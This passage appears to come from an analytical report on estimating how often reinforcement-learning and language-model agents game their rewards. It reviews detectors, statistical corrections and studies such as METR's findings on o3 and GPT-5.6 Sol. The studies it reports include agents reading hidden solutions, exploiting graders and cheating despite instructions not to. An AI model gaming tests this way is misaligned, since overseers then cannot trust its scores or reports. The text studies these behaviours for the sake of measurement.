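On policies with high benchmark scores, the judge's completion ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* interprets this as the judge being least reliable where it matters most. That is probably right, since people did better on the same comparison, but the benchmark can also be wrong. A judge that correctly gave a low rating to a flailing humanoid with a high reference reward would look inaccurate on this measure.

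| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watching rollouts | A person's time and a clear view of the outcome | Forces, small biases, rare episodes, exploits that look competent |
| Held-out metric | A written true objective that can be measured | Faults nobody wrote down, and any metric used to select policies |
| Anomaly detector | A trusted policy and a threshold | Better but unfamiliar solutions, and gaming close to the trusted policy |
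| Model judge | Images or data that show the outcome, and human ratings to check it against | Hidden outcomes, gaps between frames, high-scoring policies |

Researchers can compute the held-out metric on every run of a simulated agent, and it should include logs of physical quantities. They should also watch a random sample of runs, because if they watch only those with odd scores, they learn nothing about gaming in the others.

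### Correcting the count

If a researcher knows how often a detector makes each kind of mistake, the count of flagged runs can be corrected. The correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and it works for any detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict, including a person watching videos. It uses four quantities:

- **p** is the true share of runs that involve gaming.
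- **a** is the apparent share, meaning the share of runs that the detector flags.
- **Se** is the detector's sensitivity, the share of gaming runs that it flags.
- **Sp** is its specificity, the share of runs without gaming that it leaves unflagged.

Some flags are correct and others are false alarms. The correct ones make up Se × p of all runs. The share of runs without gaming is 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − Sp of those. Together:

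**a = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)**

Collecting the terms that contain p gives a = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp). Solving for p then gives the correction, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for model judges:

**p = (a + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)**

Suppose a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 8% of 1,000 runs. The numerator is 0.08 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.05 and the denominator is 0.6 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.57, so p is about 8.8%. The corrected figure is close to 8% only because the detector missed about 35 gaming runs and raised about 27 false alarms, which nearly cancel out.

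A small change in specificity makes a large difference. The table keeps the 8% and the sensitivity of 0.6 and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms among the 80 flagged runs | Corrected gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 13.3% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 11.9% |
| 0.97 | 27 | 8.8% |
| 0.95 | 47 | 5.5% |
| 0.92 | 80 | 0% |
| 0.90 | No possible value | −4% |

At a specificity of 0.92, the detector would flag 8% of the runs even if no agent gamed its reward, so the corrected rate is zero. If the formula gives a rate below zero, which is impossible, either the assumed specificity is too low or the sample happened to contain unusually few false alarms. When specificity is 1, the formula just divides the flagged share by the sensitivity, which is the same correction used in the five-factor model for the chance of noticing a case.

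The formula has no solution if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the detector then flags runs with and without gaming equally often. Close to that point, the corrected estimate is very unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that its variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator. A denominator of 0.57 multiplies the variance due to the flagged share by about 3, and one of 0.2 multiplies it by 25.

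*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of cases for which the right answer is known. In the example, the detector might have flagged 30 of 50 calibration runs with gaming and three of 100 without. Five more false alarms among the 100 runs without gaming would have reduced the specificity to 0.92 and the corrected rate from 8.8% to zero. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, since three false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true specificity from about 0.915 to 0.99.

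Even a large calibration set gives the wrong answer if its cases differ from those being counted. Published examples of gaming are convenient to use, but they are often the strangest ones and therefore the easiest to detect. If the detector catches 60% of famous cases but only 30% of ordinary ones, and nearly all the gaming in the 1,000 runs is ordinary, the corrected rate should be 0.05 ÷ 0.27, or about 18.5%, instead of 8.8%.

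Comparing two groups of agents raises a similar problem. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a single calibration can bias the comparison if the judge's accuracy differs between models. A judge that is less accurate on high-scoring policies, as Claude Opus 5 appeared to be, could create an apparent difference in gaming between weak and strong agents, or hide a real one.

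The safest calibration set is a random sample of the runs, including runs that the detector did not flag. Suppose the researcher closely examines all 80 flagged runs and finds gaming in 53, then examines 100 of the 920 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and finds it in four. At that rate, about 37 of the unflagged runs involve gaming, so the total is about 90 of 1,000 runs, or 9%. The uncertainty comes mostly from those four cases, because finding one more would have added about nine to the total. The close examination also has to be more accurate than the original detector, for example by using force logs or many more rollouts from each policy.

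## Measuring the rate in controlled training experiments

Researchers can train many agents on a proxy reward, which differs from the true objective, and count how often performance on the true objective falls as the proxy reward rises. They fix the denominator in advance, so the rate does not depend on whether anyone noticed or reported a case.

The rate still depends on which environments, proxies and true objectives researchers choose. They have written the proxy rewards themselves, generated them at random, and added a separate true objective to standard benchmarks.

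### Proxies written by hand

Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 that the true objective fell under five of the nine proxy rewards they had written. They grouped the proxies by the type of fault they had built in. Some measured the right quantities but weighted one of them wrongly, others used a different quantity to represent the same idea, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the environment.

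| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies | True objective fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

Proxies with wrong weights led to a fall in one case out of four, while proxies with other faults led to a fall in four out of five. With only nine proxies, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in the same direction about one time in six. But if the difference is real, the overall rate of 56% depends on how many proxies of each kind the team happened to write.

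Pan and colleagues trained agents with standard algorithms of the time and varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and scored lower on the true objective. In four of the five cases the fall was abrupt, which they call a phase transition. A rate measured on agents just below such a threshold could be close to zero and still be a poor predictor of the rate slightly above it.

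The experiments also covered three other kinds of capability, each in one environment. In the video game Riverraid, the true objective first rose and then fell as agents trained longer on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. In the traffic simulation, cars that could control their acceleration more finely scored lower on the true objective. In the epidemic simulation, agents with better information about infections also scored slightly lower. The proxy reward stayed about the same in the last two tests, so a strict count of cases where the proxy rises and the true objective falls would exclude them.

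Pan and colleagues marked one Riverraid proxy as causing no misalignment, apparently because larger networks did not lower the true objective. Longer training did lower it, however, and counting this proxy would raise the total from five in nine to six in nine, or 67%. Also counting the other Riverraid proxy, under which the plane froze at the start of the level, would raise it to seven in nine, or 78%.

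The share of individual policies that Pan and colleagues labelled problematic for their detector test also varied by task, from 7 of 23 (30%) on one traffic task to 9 of 12 (75%) on another. The set seems to include all four traffic proxies. They labelled most of the policies trained on each of the two proxies with a wrong weight as problematic, although they had recorded no fall in true score under one of those two. They based the labels on how policies' true scores ranked against one another, but identified falls by comparing large networks with small ones, so the two counts need not match.

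Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between each proxy and the true objective over 30 rollouts. It was clearly positive in most cases, even where gaming occurred, and negative only for the proxy that rewarded average speed at the merge. A quick check like this would therefore not have separated the harmful proxies from the rest.

### Proxies generated at random

In their 2023 study, Karwowski and colleagues generated small problems of several kinds instead of choosing faults by hand. The problems included grids, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees and environments with random transitions. The random environments had up to 512 states and two to four actions.

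For each problem they drew a true reward R₀ and an unrelated reward R₁ at random, and blended them into ten proxies:

**Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁**

A proxy with t near 0 is almost identical to the true reward, and one with t = 1 is unrelated to it. The researchers then used value iteration to calculate the policy for each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. Because they calculated the policies instead of training agents by trial and error, none of the falls in true reward can be due to an agent failing to learn.

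The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The effective sample is smaller than 30,400, because half of the cases repeat the experiment with a second way of setting the optimisation pressure, and each problem is used with ten proxies. If both halves used the same problems, there were about 1,520 problems, which is still a much larger sample than nine.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain why a fall happens under some proxies and not others. In an invented example, a robot starts out idle and can spend its day washing floors or emptying bins. The true objective gives 2 points for a full day of floors and 1 point for a full day of bins. The proxy gives 2 for floors and 3 for bins.

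1. While the robot still has idle time, training adds work of both kinds in the ratio that raises the proxy fastest, which is 2 to 3. Both scores go up.
2. The idle time runs out when the robot spends 40% of the day on floors and 60% on bins. The true score is now 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.
3. The proxy can rise further only if bins replace floors. Training continues until the robot does nothing but bins, and the true score falls to 1.

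The best possible true score is 2, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the true objective peaks at 0.7 and ends at 0.5. If the proxy instead gives 3 for floors and 2 for bins, its weights are still wrong, but when the idle time runs out, training replaces bins with floors and the true score climbs to 2. The same thing happens in larger problems, where the limits on what a policy can do form a many-sided shape. Training first moves in a direction that improves both scores, then meets a side of the shape and has to move along it, which may raise or lower the true score.

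On this account, the fall becomes more likely the further the proxy is from the true reward. This is consistent with the experiments, in which proxies further from the true reward produced larger falls. Using only values of t below 0.2 would therefore probably have produced a lower rate, and using only values above 0.8 a higher one. Karwowski and colleagues spread the ten values over the whole range, which is sensible for studying the effect, but nobody knows how far the rewards that designers write tend to be from what they want.

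The mix of environments also affects the results. Environments with random transitions supplied about 35% of the cases because the researchers tried more combinations of settings in them. The size of the falls differed between kinds of environment.

Any fall above zero counted, however small. Karwowski and colleagues report that the sizes of the falls roughly follow an exponential distribution, so there are many small falls and few large ones. Suppose the average fall were 10% of the range between the worst and best possible true scores (an invented figure). An exponential distribution would then give these rates:

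| Smallest fall that counts | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Any fall | 19.3% |
| 5% of the range | 11.7% |
| 10% of the range | 7.1% |
| 20% of the range | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction says that the effect occurs "with high probability", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of about one case in five. Its later description of the effect as common but not universal is closer to the result.

### Standard benchmarks with a second score

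Problems with a few hundred states are very different from the games and simulated bodies that most researchers train agents on. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, recorded 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Five were Atari games, four were moving bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and three were navigation tasks on a grid. The researchers built the other three environments, including one called Proxy Trap, to provoke specification gaming.

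A panel of three reinforcement learning researchers and two industry practitioners agreed on a true objective for each environment. Three experts then labelled 2,156 of the episodes. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.847 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each of the remaining 13,091 episodes counted as gaming if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it.

| Group | Expert-labelled episodes | All episodes |
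|---|---|---|
| All environments | 21.3% | 23.7% |
| Atari | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| MuJoCo | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| A3C (the algorithm with the highest rate) | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| SAC (the algorithm with the lowest rate) | 17.8% | 19.3% |

Shihab and colleagues warn that the labels in the second column are circular, because the detectors produce both the verdict and the evidence for it. The similarity between the two columns is therefore weak support for either, and the experts' 21.3% is the better figure.

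In January 2026 the same team revised the paper, extended it to language models, and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The rates in the table come from the July 2025 version and are best cited with that date.

The published figures suggest that the three environments built to provoke gaming did not inflate the overall rate. Shihab and colleagues report the most gaming in Atari and the least in MuJoCo, so the rate in the purpose-built environments must lie between MuJoCo's 16.2% and Atari's 28.7%. If each of the 15 environments supplied an equal share of the labelled episodes, the grid tasks and the purpose-built environments together averaged about 18.5%. Since the rate in the grid tasks was at least 16.2%, the purpose-built environments could then have averaged at most about 21%. Removing them would leave the overall rate unchanged or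 raise it by about one percentage point.

Oddly, agents gamed Breakout and Pong more often than environments designed as traps. The traps may not have worked very well, or the experts and detectors may have counted ordinary quirks of play as gaming. Shihab and colleagues attribute the high Atari rate to the games' discrete actions (the agent picks from a short list of moves), but the games differ from the continuous-control environments in many other ways. The paper's discussion also misstates the gap when it says the rate for discrete actions is "31.2% higher" than for continuous control. In the full data, 31.2% is the Atari rate itself, which is 12.8 percentage points, or about 70%, higher than the MuJoCo rate.

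The choice of true objective could explain part of the MuJoCo rate. The panel chose energy efficiency, whereas the usual reward for these simulated bodies is mainly for moving forward. An agent that runs fast but wastes energy would do badly on the panel's objective, although the benchmark's designers might be happy with it.

These rates are per episode, recorded during training, so they also measure something different from a rate per trained policy. With ten random seeds for each combination of environment and algorithm, there were at most 750 training runs, or about 20 recorded episodes per run if every combination was used. But Shihab and colleagues write that gaming typically emerged between episodes 200 and 800, so the recorded episodes must be a selection from longer runs. A selection weighted towards the middle or end of training would contain more gaming than one weighted towards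 the start.

### From flagged episodes to actual cases

Shihab and colleagues compared the detectors with the experts' labels. They report that 78.4% of flagged episodes involved gaming (precision) and that the detectors flagged 81.7% of gaming episodes (recall, or sensitivity).

Both figures describe the same group of episodes, the ones that were correctly flagged. Their number is the flagged total times the precision, and it is also the true total times the recall. Setting the two equal gives:

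**true cases = flagged cases × 0.784 ÷ 0.817 ≈ 0.96 × flagged cases**

Of 1,000 flagged episodes, 784 would be real cases and 216 would be false alarms. Those 784 are 81.7% of all real cases, so the total would be about 960, of which the detectors would have missed 176. The misses nearly offset the false alarms, so the correction only lowers the 23.7% rate to about 22.7%.

The factor of 0.96 is valid only for data like the labelled set, because precision depends on how common gaming is. When gaming is rare, most episodes contain none, and any flag on those episodes is a false alarm. The published figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6.1% of the labelled episodes without gaming. The table holds that share and the recall fixed and varies only the true rate of gaming.

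| True gaming rate | Episodes flagged | Precision | Rate after multiplying by 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.3% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 21.3% | 22.2% | 78% | 21.3% |
| 10% | 13.7% | 60% | 13.1% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 21% | 7.3% |

A laboratory where 2% of episodes involve gaming would estimate 7.3%, more than three times the true rate. Correcting with sensitivity and specificity avoids this error, since neither changes merely because gaming becomes rarer.

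The 0.96 figure may not apply even to the other 13,091 episodes. Shihab and colleagues describe a combined detector that weights the six verdicts by confidence and past accuracy, but they labelled the large set with a simpler rule that required three detectors to agree. If the precision and recall were measured for the weighted detector, they don't describe the simpler rule.

The simpler rule also has a large effect on the count. In 18.3% of the episodes without expert labels, only one or two detectors raised a flag. Three or more did so in about 24%, if the published 23.7% combines the experts' labels with the detectors' flags. Accepting a single flag would therefore have raised the rate to about 42%.

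The detector for reward-signal tampering uses the 90th percentile of the anomaly scores in its training data as its threshold, so it would flag roughly 10% of similar episodes even if no agent had tampered with anything. This matters less when three detectors have to flag the same episode, but the results of detectors that use the same rewards are unlikely to be independent.

The paper also contains a more basic inconsistency. It reports gaming in 21.3% of the 2,156 labelled episodes, but its description of a rival detector calls all 2,156 "non-hacking". The second statement is probably a mistake, but it concerns the only data in the study that do not depend on the detectors. Until another group repeats the labelling, the 21.3% is best treated as one team's estimate for one collection of episodes.

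### Why these rates do not carry over to ordinary practice

The three headline rates have different units and different tests for gaming, so averaging them would make no sense.

| Study | What it counted | What counted as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 9 handwritten proxies | True objective lower for more capable agents | 56% |
| Karwowski and colleagues | 30,400 cases with randomly blended proxies | Any drop from the peak of the true return | 19.3% |
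| Shihab and colleagues | 2,156 episodes, mostly from standard benchmarks | Experts' judgment | 21.3% |

The first two rates also apply only to rewards already known to be wrong, because Pan and colleagues set out to study misspecified rewards. In practice, a designer may write a reward function that differs from the true objective only in ways that never matter. To estimate a rate for all reward functions, one would have to multiply the 56% by the share of them with faults of this kind, then add any gaming that occurs under the rest.

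Even among faulty rewards, the mix of faults in an experiment may differ from the mix in ordinary practice. Suppose that 90% of the faults in practice are wrong weights, because designers mostly know what to measure and struggle with how much each part should count. In the nine handwritten proxies, the rate was 25% for wrong weights and 80% for other faults. With the new mix, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 31%, instead of 56%. The 90% is invented, and the 25% and 80% are based on four and five proxies, but the calculation shows that the mix alone could nearly halve the rate.

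In a second experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained 600 agents in five custom environments to measure how three properties of the reward affect the rate of gaming. Gaming was 31.2 percentage points less frequent when the reward matched the true objective closely than when it matched poorly, assuming the published effect is a difference between two rates. Rewards that arrived often, instead of only at the end of a task, lowered the rate by 18.7 points, and complicated reward functions raised it by 9.4 points. The first effect is larger than the 21.3% in the main study, so a team could change the overall rate substantially by choosing how many well-matched rewards to include.

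These experiments also keep the reward fixed, whereas a designer working by trial and error would revise it. The measured rates are therefore more relevant to first drafts of reward functions than to published ones.

Intervention can change the rate even when the environments and proxies stay the same. Karwowski and colleagues devised a rule that stops training once the proxy reward is rising too slowly relative to how much the policy is changing. The limit depends on how far the proxy could be from the true reward, which the designer has to estimate. When they supplied a correct limit, the rule prevented all of the falls, reducing the rate from 19.3% to zero. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the true return on average, depending on the environment.

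Shihab and colleagues found a smaller effect in simulations of a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot. Gaming occurred in 11.6% to 18.7% of episodes, and their countermeasures reduced that to between 2.9% and 4.2%. They expect worse results outside a simulation, where conditions change and false alarms cost money.

Selection can also push the measured rates down. All three studies relied on a written true objective, which misses harms nobody thought to score. The generated problems were tiny, with few hidden exploits for an agent to find. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents gamed more often under five of their proxies. If that pattern holds, results from 2022 networks may also understate the rate for larger networks trained on the same rewards.

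Comparisons within a study are easier to generalize than overall rates, because the choice of environments affects both sides of the comparison. In two of the studies, which used very different problems, a closer match between the proxy and the true objective reduced gaming. A usable estimate of the rate in ordinary practice would require proxies from a different source. Researchers could ask working designers to write reward functions for tasks chosen in advance. The researchers would then save every draft, train several agents on each, and count gaming before and after the designers had a chance to revise.

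## Reading the rates measured in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a command line, and reading the results. Researchers who study gaming in these agents can usually state a denominator, the total number of attempts, which the compilers of classical examples could not do. Every attempt leaves a log, mostly in ordinary text, that a person or a program can search. Evaluators also repeat tasks many times, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next, and they have to count every attempt to calculate a success rate.

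The published rates nevertheless run from 0% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the researchers measured gaming, so it helps to put four questions to any published rate:

1. Did the researchers plant the loophole, or was it there by accident?
2. What is the unit (a task, an attempt or a series of attempts)?
3. Who or what decided whether a case was gaming?
4. How did the researchers choose the tasks and the runs?

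### Loopholes that researchers planted

Researchers build planted loopholes into a task to see whether agents use them, while natural loopholes are mistakes by the task's designers. Gaming is much easier to detect when the loophole is planted, because the researchers know what to look for.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in 21 text-based games such as Wordle. Each game came with simulated files that held, depending on the game, the solution, buggy source code, or the opponent's instructions, which the model could read or change. Twelve models each played five trajectories per game, where a trajectory is three games in a row that the model remembers. On average, the models hacked in 17.2% of trajectories, ranging from 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

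The type of loophole mattered even more than the model. The average rate was 3.8% for changing an opponent's instructions and 34.8% for exploiting a bug. The overall rate of 17.2% weights the four types equally, although 13 games had a hidden solution and only five had a bug. Weighting each type by its number of games would lower the average to about 15%.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher rate, 57.1%, for seven agents on three kinds of machine-learning task. The agents wrote code to improve predictions on a public test set, and every task had a shortcut that raised the public score without helping on a hidden test set. In two kinds of task, the public test data overlapped with the training data, so an agent could look up values that no model could have predicted without the overlap. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so a model that didn't use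 the shortcut could be right only about half the time.

The 57.1% rate is the average of three tasks: 82.5% on one overlap task, 72.5% on the other, and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Adding a second coin-flip task with the same rate would have lowered the average to about 47%, and leaving out the coin-flip task would have raised it to 77.5%.

It is debatable whether looking up the overlapping values was gaming. In half of the runs, the instructions asked agents to raise the public score and did not mention that the method should work on new data. Using each customer's past purchases is sensible if a company wants to forecast purchases by its existing customers, and is a fault only if it wants forecasts for new ones. But Prasad and colleagues have a good answer to this objection, because in the other half of the runs they added a rule against leakage, duplicates and overlap, and the rate fell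 only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

The overlap tasks left agents free to build an honest model instead, but several of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* offer no honest way to score well. In two coding settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so any program that passes every test counts as gaming. In a sales setting, the valid sales do not add up to the agent's quota. A rate from such a setting measures how often an agent games the task when it cannot succeed honestly, and the agent may behave differently when it can.

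The paper's most useful result comes from comparing models before and after reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems such as mathematics and coding. Gaming rose in all four pairs of models, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that started at 10% would end between 13.2% and 27%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

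Some of that increase may reflect greater ability. An agent has to be able to operate the tools to game the task, and the models without reasoning training had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings.

### Shortcuts left in place

It is sometimes unclear whether a loophole was planted or accidental. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The grader's files sat near the files the agent needed. Thaman writes that this placement copies common practice and that the benchmark contains no seeded exploits. But Thaman also describes the main tasks as designed to elicit reward hacking, so they are not a fair sample of ordinary work.

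The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without the usual fine-tuning on examples first. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

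Thaman then closed the shortcuts by restricting file access, checking each step and protecting the grader. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents were the same in both conditions, so a rate of this kind depends on the environment as well as the agent.

The rate also depends on how hard the honest solution is. When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding any exploits, the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the two Claude models that had never gamed reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking in most of their games as they raised the difficulty. A benchmark's designer can therefore change the rate substantially by choosing how hard to make the tasks.

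### What counts as one case

Roth and colleagues counted a trajectory as hacked if the model hacked at least one of its three games. The rate per game would be 5.7% if each hacked trajectory had only one hacked game, and 17.2% if all three were hacked. In a separate experiment with ten games in a row, models that had hacked once almost always did so again, but they often needed several games to discover the loophole. The rate per game is therefore probably between the two figures.

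The 57.1% that Prasad and colleagues report is a share of judges' decisions, with two judges assessing each run. Counting only the runs on which both judges agreed gives a similar rate, 57.9%. The rate depends more on whether one includes runs in which the agent did very little. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and its rate is 20.8% with those runs and 46.8% without them.

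In one setting in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, the model acts as a customer service agent and has to send every customer a link for rating its work. Its gaming rate is the share of rude customers who don't get the link minus the share of friendly customers who don't, with negative results set to zero. A model that forgets the link at random, treating both groups alike, will still have an average rate slightly above zero, because positive differences that arise by chance are kept while the negative ones that would balance them are set to zero.

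Thaman measures rates per task step or per chain of linked tasks. Each model apparently faced about 275 of these cases, including 60 steps in each of four task families and 35 chains. DeepSeek-V3's published rate for one family is 0.4%, but one flagged step out of 60 would be 1.7%. Even if all 35 chains belonged to that family, one flagged case out of 95 would be about 1.1%, so the 0.4% can't be a simple share of the cases described. Thaman warns against ranking models whose rates are close together, and this discrepancy is another reason to treat all the rates below 1% as roughly equal.

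### How runs enter the count

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had three annotators review each of 456 trajectories and found gaming in 314 (69%). They write that this "confirms the scale of this problem" in more than 31,000 public runs. However, the 69% applies only to those 456 trajectories, which the paper does not describe as a random sample.

| Source | Runs available | Trajectories selected | With gaming |
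|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 23,648 | 55 | 48 (87%) |
| ClawsBench | 7,834 | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Not stated | 383 | 252 (66%) |

Zheng and colleagues required complete records for each trajectory and deliberately included both naturally occurring and elicited exploits. All 31,000 runs came from SkillsBench and ClawsBench, but those two benchmarks supplied only 73 of the 456 trajectories. The other 383 came from automated checks published by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

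The selected trajectories are consistent with almost any rate of gaming in the original runs. For SkillsBench, the rate would be 0.2% if the 48 gaming trajectories were the only gaming runs among its 23,648, and nearly 100% if the seven honest trajectories were the only honest runs.

A collection like this is still useful for testing detectors, which need many examples of gaming. Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks, offers a labelled set of 1,000 trials for that purpose. The set contains 842 trials with reward hacking, 154 clean trials and four refusals, but the 84% share with hacking is not a rate for agents in general.

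Selecting which runs to check can also leave gaming out of a count. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have said they will run an agent judge over all passing trials submitted to its leaderboard. That is a sensible way to protect a leaderboard, but it misses agents that tried to cheat and failed. Cutting runs short would also miss attempts, because the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied.

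### Who or what does the judging

Roth and colleagues used software that flags hacks by a fixed rule. The rule is consistent, but it detects only the planted loopholes, so it would miss a model that found a different one. It also flags a model for opening the hidden solution, even if the model then ignores it.

Thaman's rules search the logs for several kinds of exploit, and Thaman checked a sample of runs by hand. Of 50 flagged runs, 47 were real cases of gaming. None of 50 unflagged runs contained gaming, but a sample of that size is compatible with missed gaming in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. Eight of the 13 models had a total rate below that, so most of their gaming could have gone unnoticed.

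Prasad and colleagues used two language models as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which agreed on 93.6% of runs. A third judge from a different developer gave a similar overall rate, 59.5%. The judges could see whether an agent's gains disappeared on the hidden test set, which is an unusual advantage. The two main judges agreed less on the coin-flip task, where one classed 11.7% of runs as gaming and the other 21.0%. Agents often read the test labels in that task, but under the judges' instructions this was not gaming in itself if the submitted solution did not depend on the labels. A definition that counted any reading of the labels as gaming would have produced a higher rate from the same runs.

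A judge with less evidence can do very badly. Zheng and colleagues gave a language-model judge only the task, the agent's transcript and the final result. It flagged 35% of the gaming runs and 62.5% of the honest ones (a sensitivity of 0.35 and a specificity of 0.375), so the share of runs it flagged would fall as gaming became more common.

### Tasks that nobody built to invite gaming

Natural loopholes are more useful for estimating a base rate. The post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports on tasks that METR had tried to make robust to cheating. An early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a suite that mostly tests software skills. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed every run.

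METR suggests that the gap arose partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to exploit. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the two suites used different software to connect the model to its tools. METR also looked for gaming differently on each. On HCAST, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the model's outputs and people reviewed the runs it flagged. On RE-Bench, people examined runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming. Reading every run turned up many more cases, because many attempts at gaming had failed and so had not produced high scores.

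METR also tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, which gives a rough idea of how many cases each one misses. Both methods found the same two cases, the model reader found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total at 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, so the model reader caught about two thirds of the cases. If it caught the same share on HCAST, the 0.7% rate there should be about 1%. Five cases are far too few for a firm estimate, and both methods may miss the same subtle cases, but a correction of that size would explain very little of the 43-fold gap.

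Some of METR's cases are judgment calls. In one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. Although the code could not find any answers, METR counted these runs as gaming because o3 might have learned the habit by gaming in training. A count limited to successful exploits would exclude them.

METR knows of only one case in which a human tester gamed a task the way the models did, even though the testers were paid more for higher scores. But the testers could cheat in easier ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

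The wording of the instructions can change a rate, but not reliably. METR told o3 in several ways not to cheat on one task, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of 20 attempts with each wording. By contrast, Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that telling agents not to look for solutions online was "surprisingly effective".

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five existing benchmarks and found that frontier models could hack 323 of them, or 16%. Like the share of flawed reward functions, this figure measures opportunities for gaming, whether or not agents usually take them.

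### When gaming decides the result

METR (2026) could not settle on a capability score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

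| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. They differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine the estimate for a strong model. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

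METR says that it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools, but it gives no percentage. A percentage would also have needed a careful definition, because METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. The second category could include breaking a rule without exploiting any flaw in the scoring.

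Developers could publish better rates than outsiders because they hold training logs and usage records. Anthropic has measured how often its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models exploit realistic coding tasks. But according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Anthropic gave limited details and did not release the tasks, so other researchers cannot check how it chose the tasks or the loopholes.

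In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then shared the 15 highest-scoring queries and 10 chosen at random from the rest. Ten random queries are too few to show how much the classifier missed. Even if all 10 were clean, about a quarter of the unflagged queries could still involve gaming.

### The rates side by side

| Source | Opportunity | Unit | Judge | Result |
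|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Planted | Three games in a row | Fixed software rule | 17.2% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Planted | One judge's decision on one run | Two language models | 57.1% |
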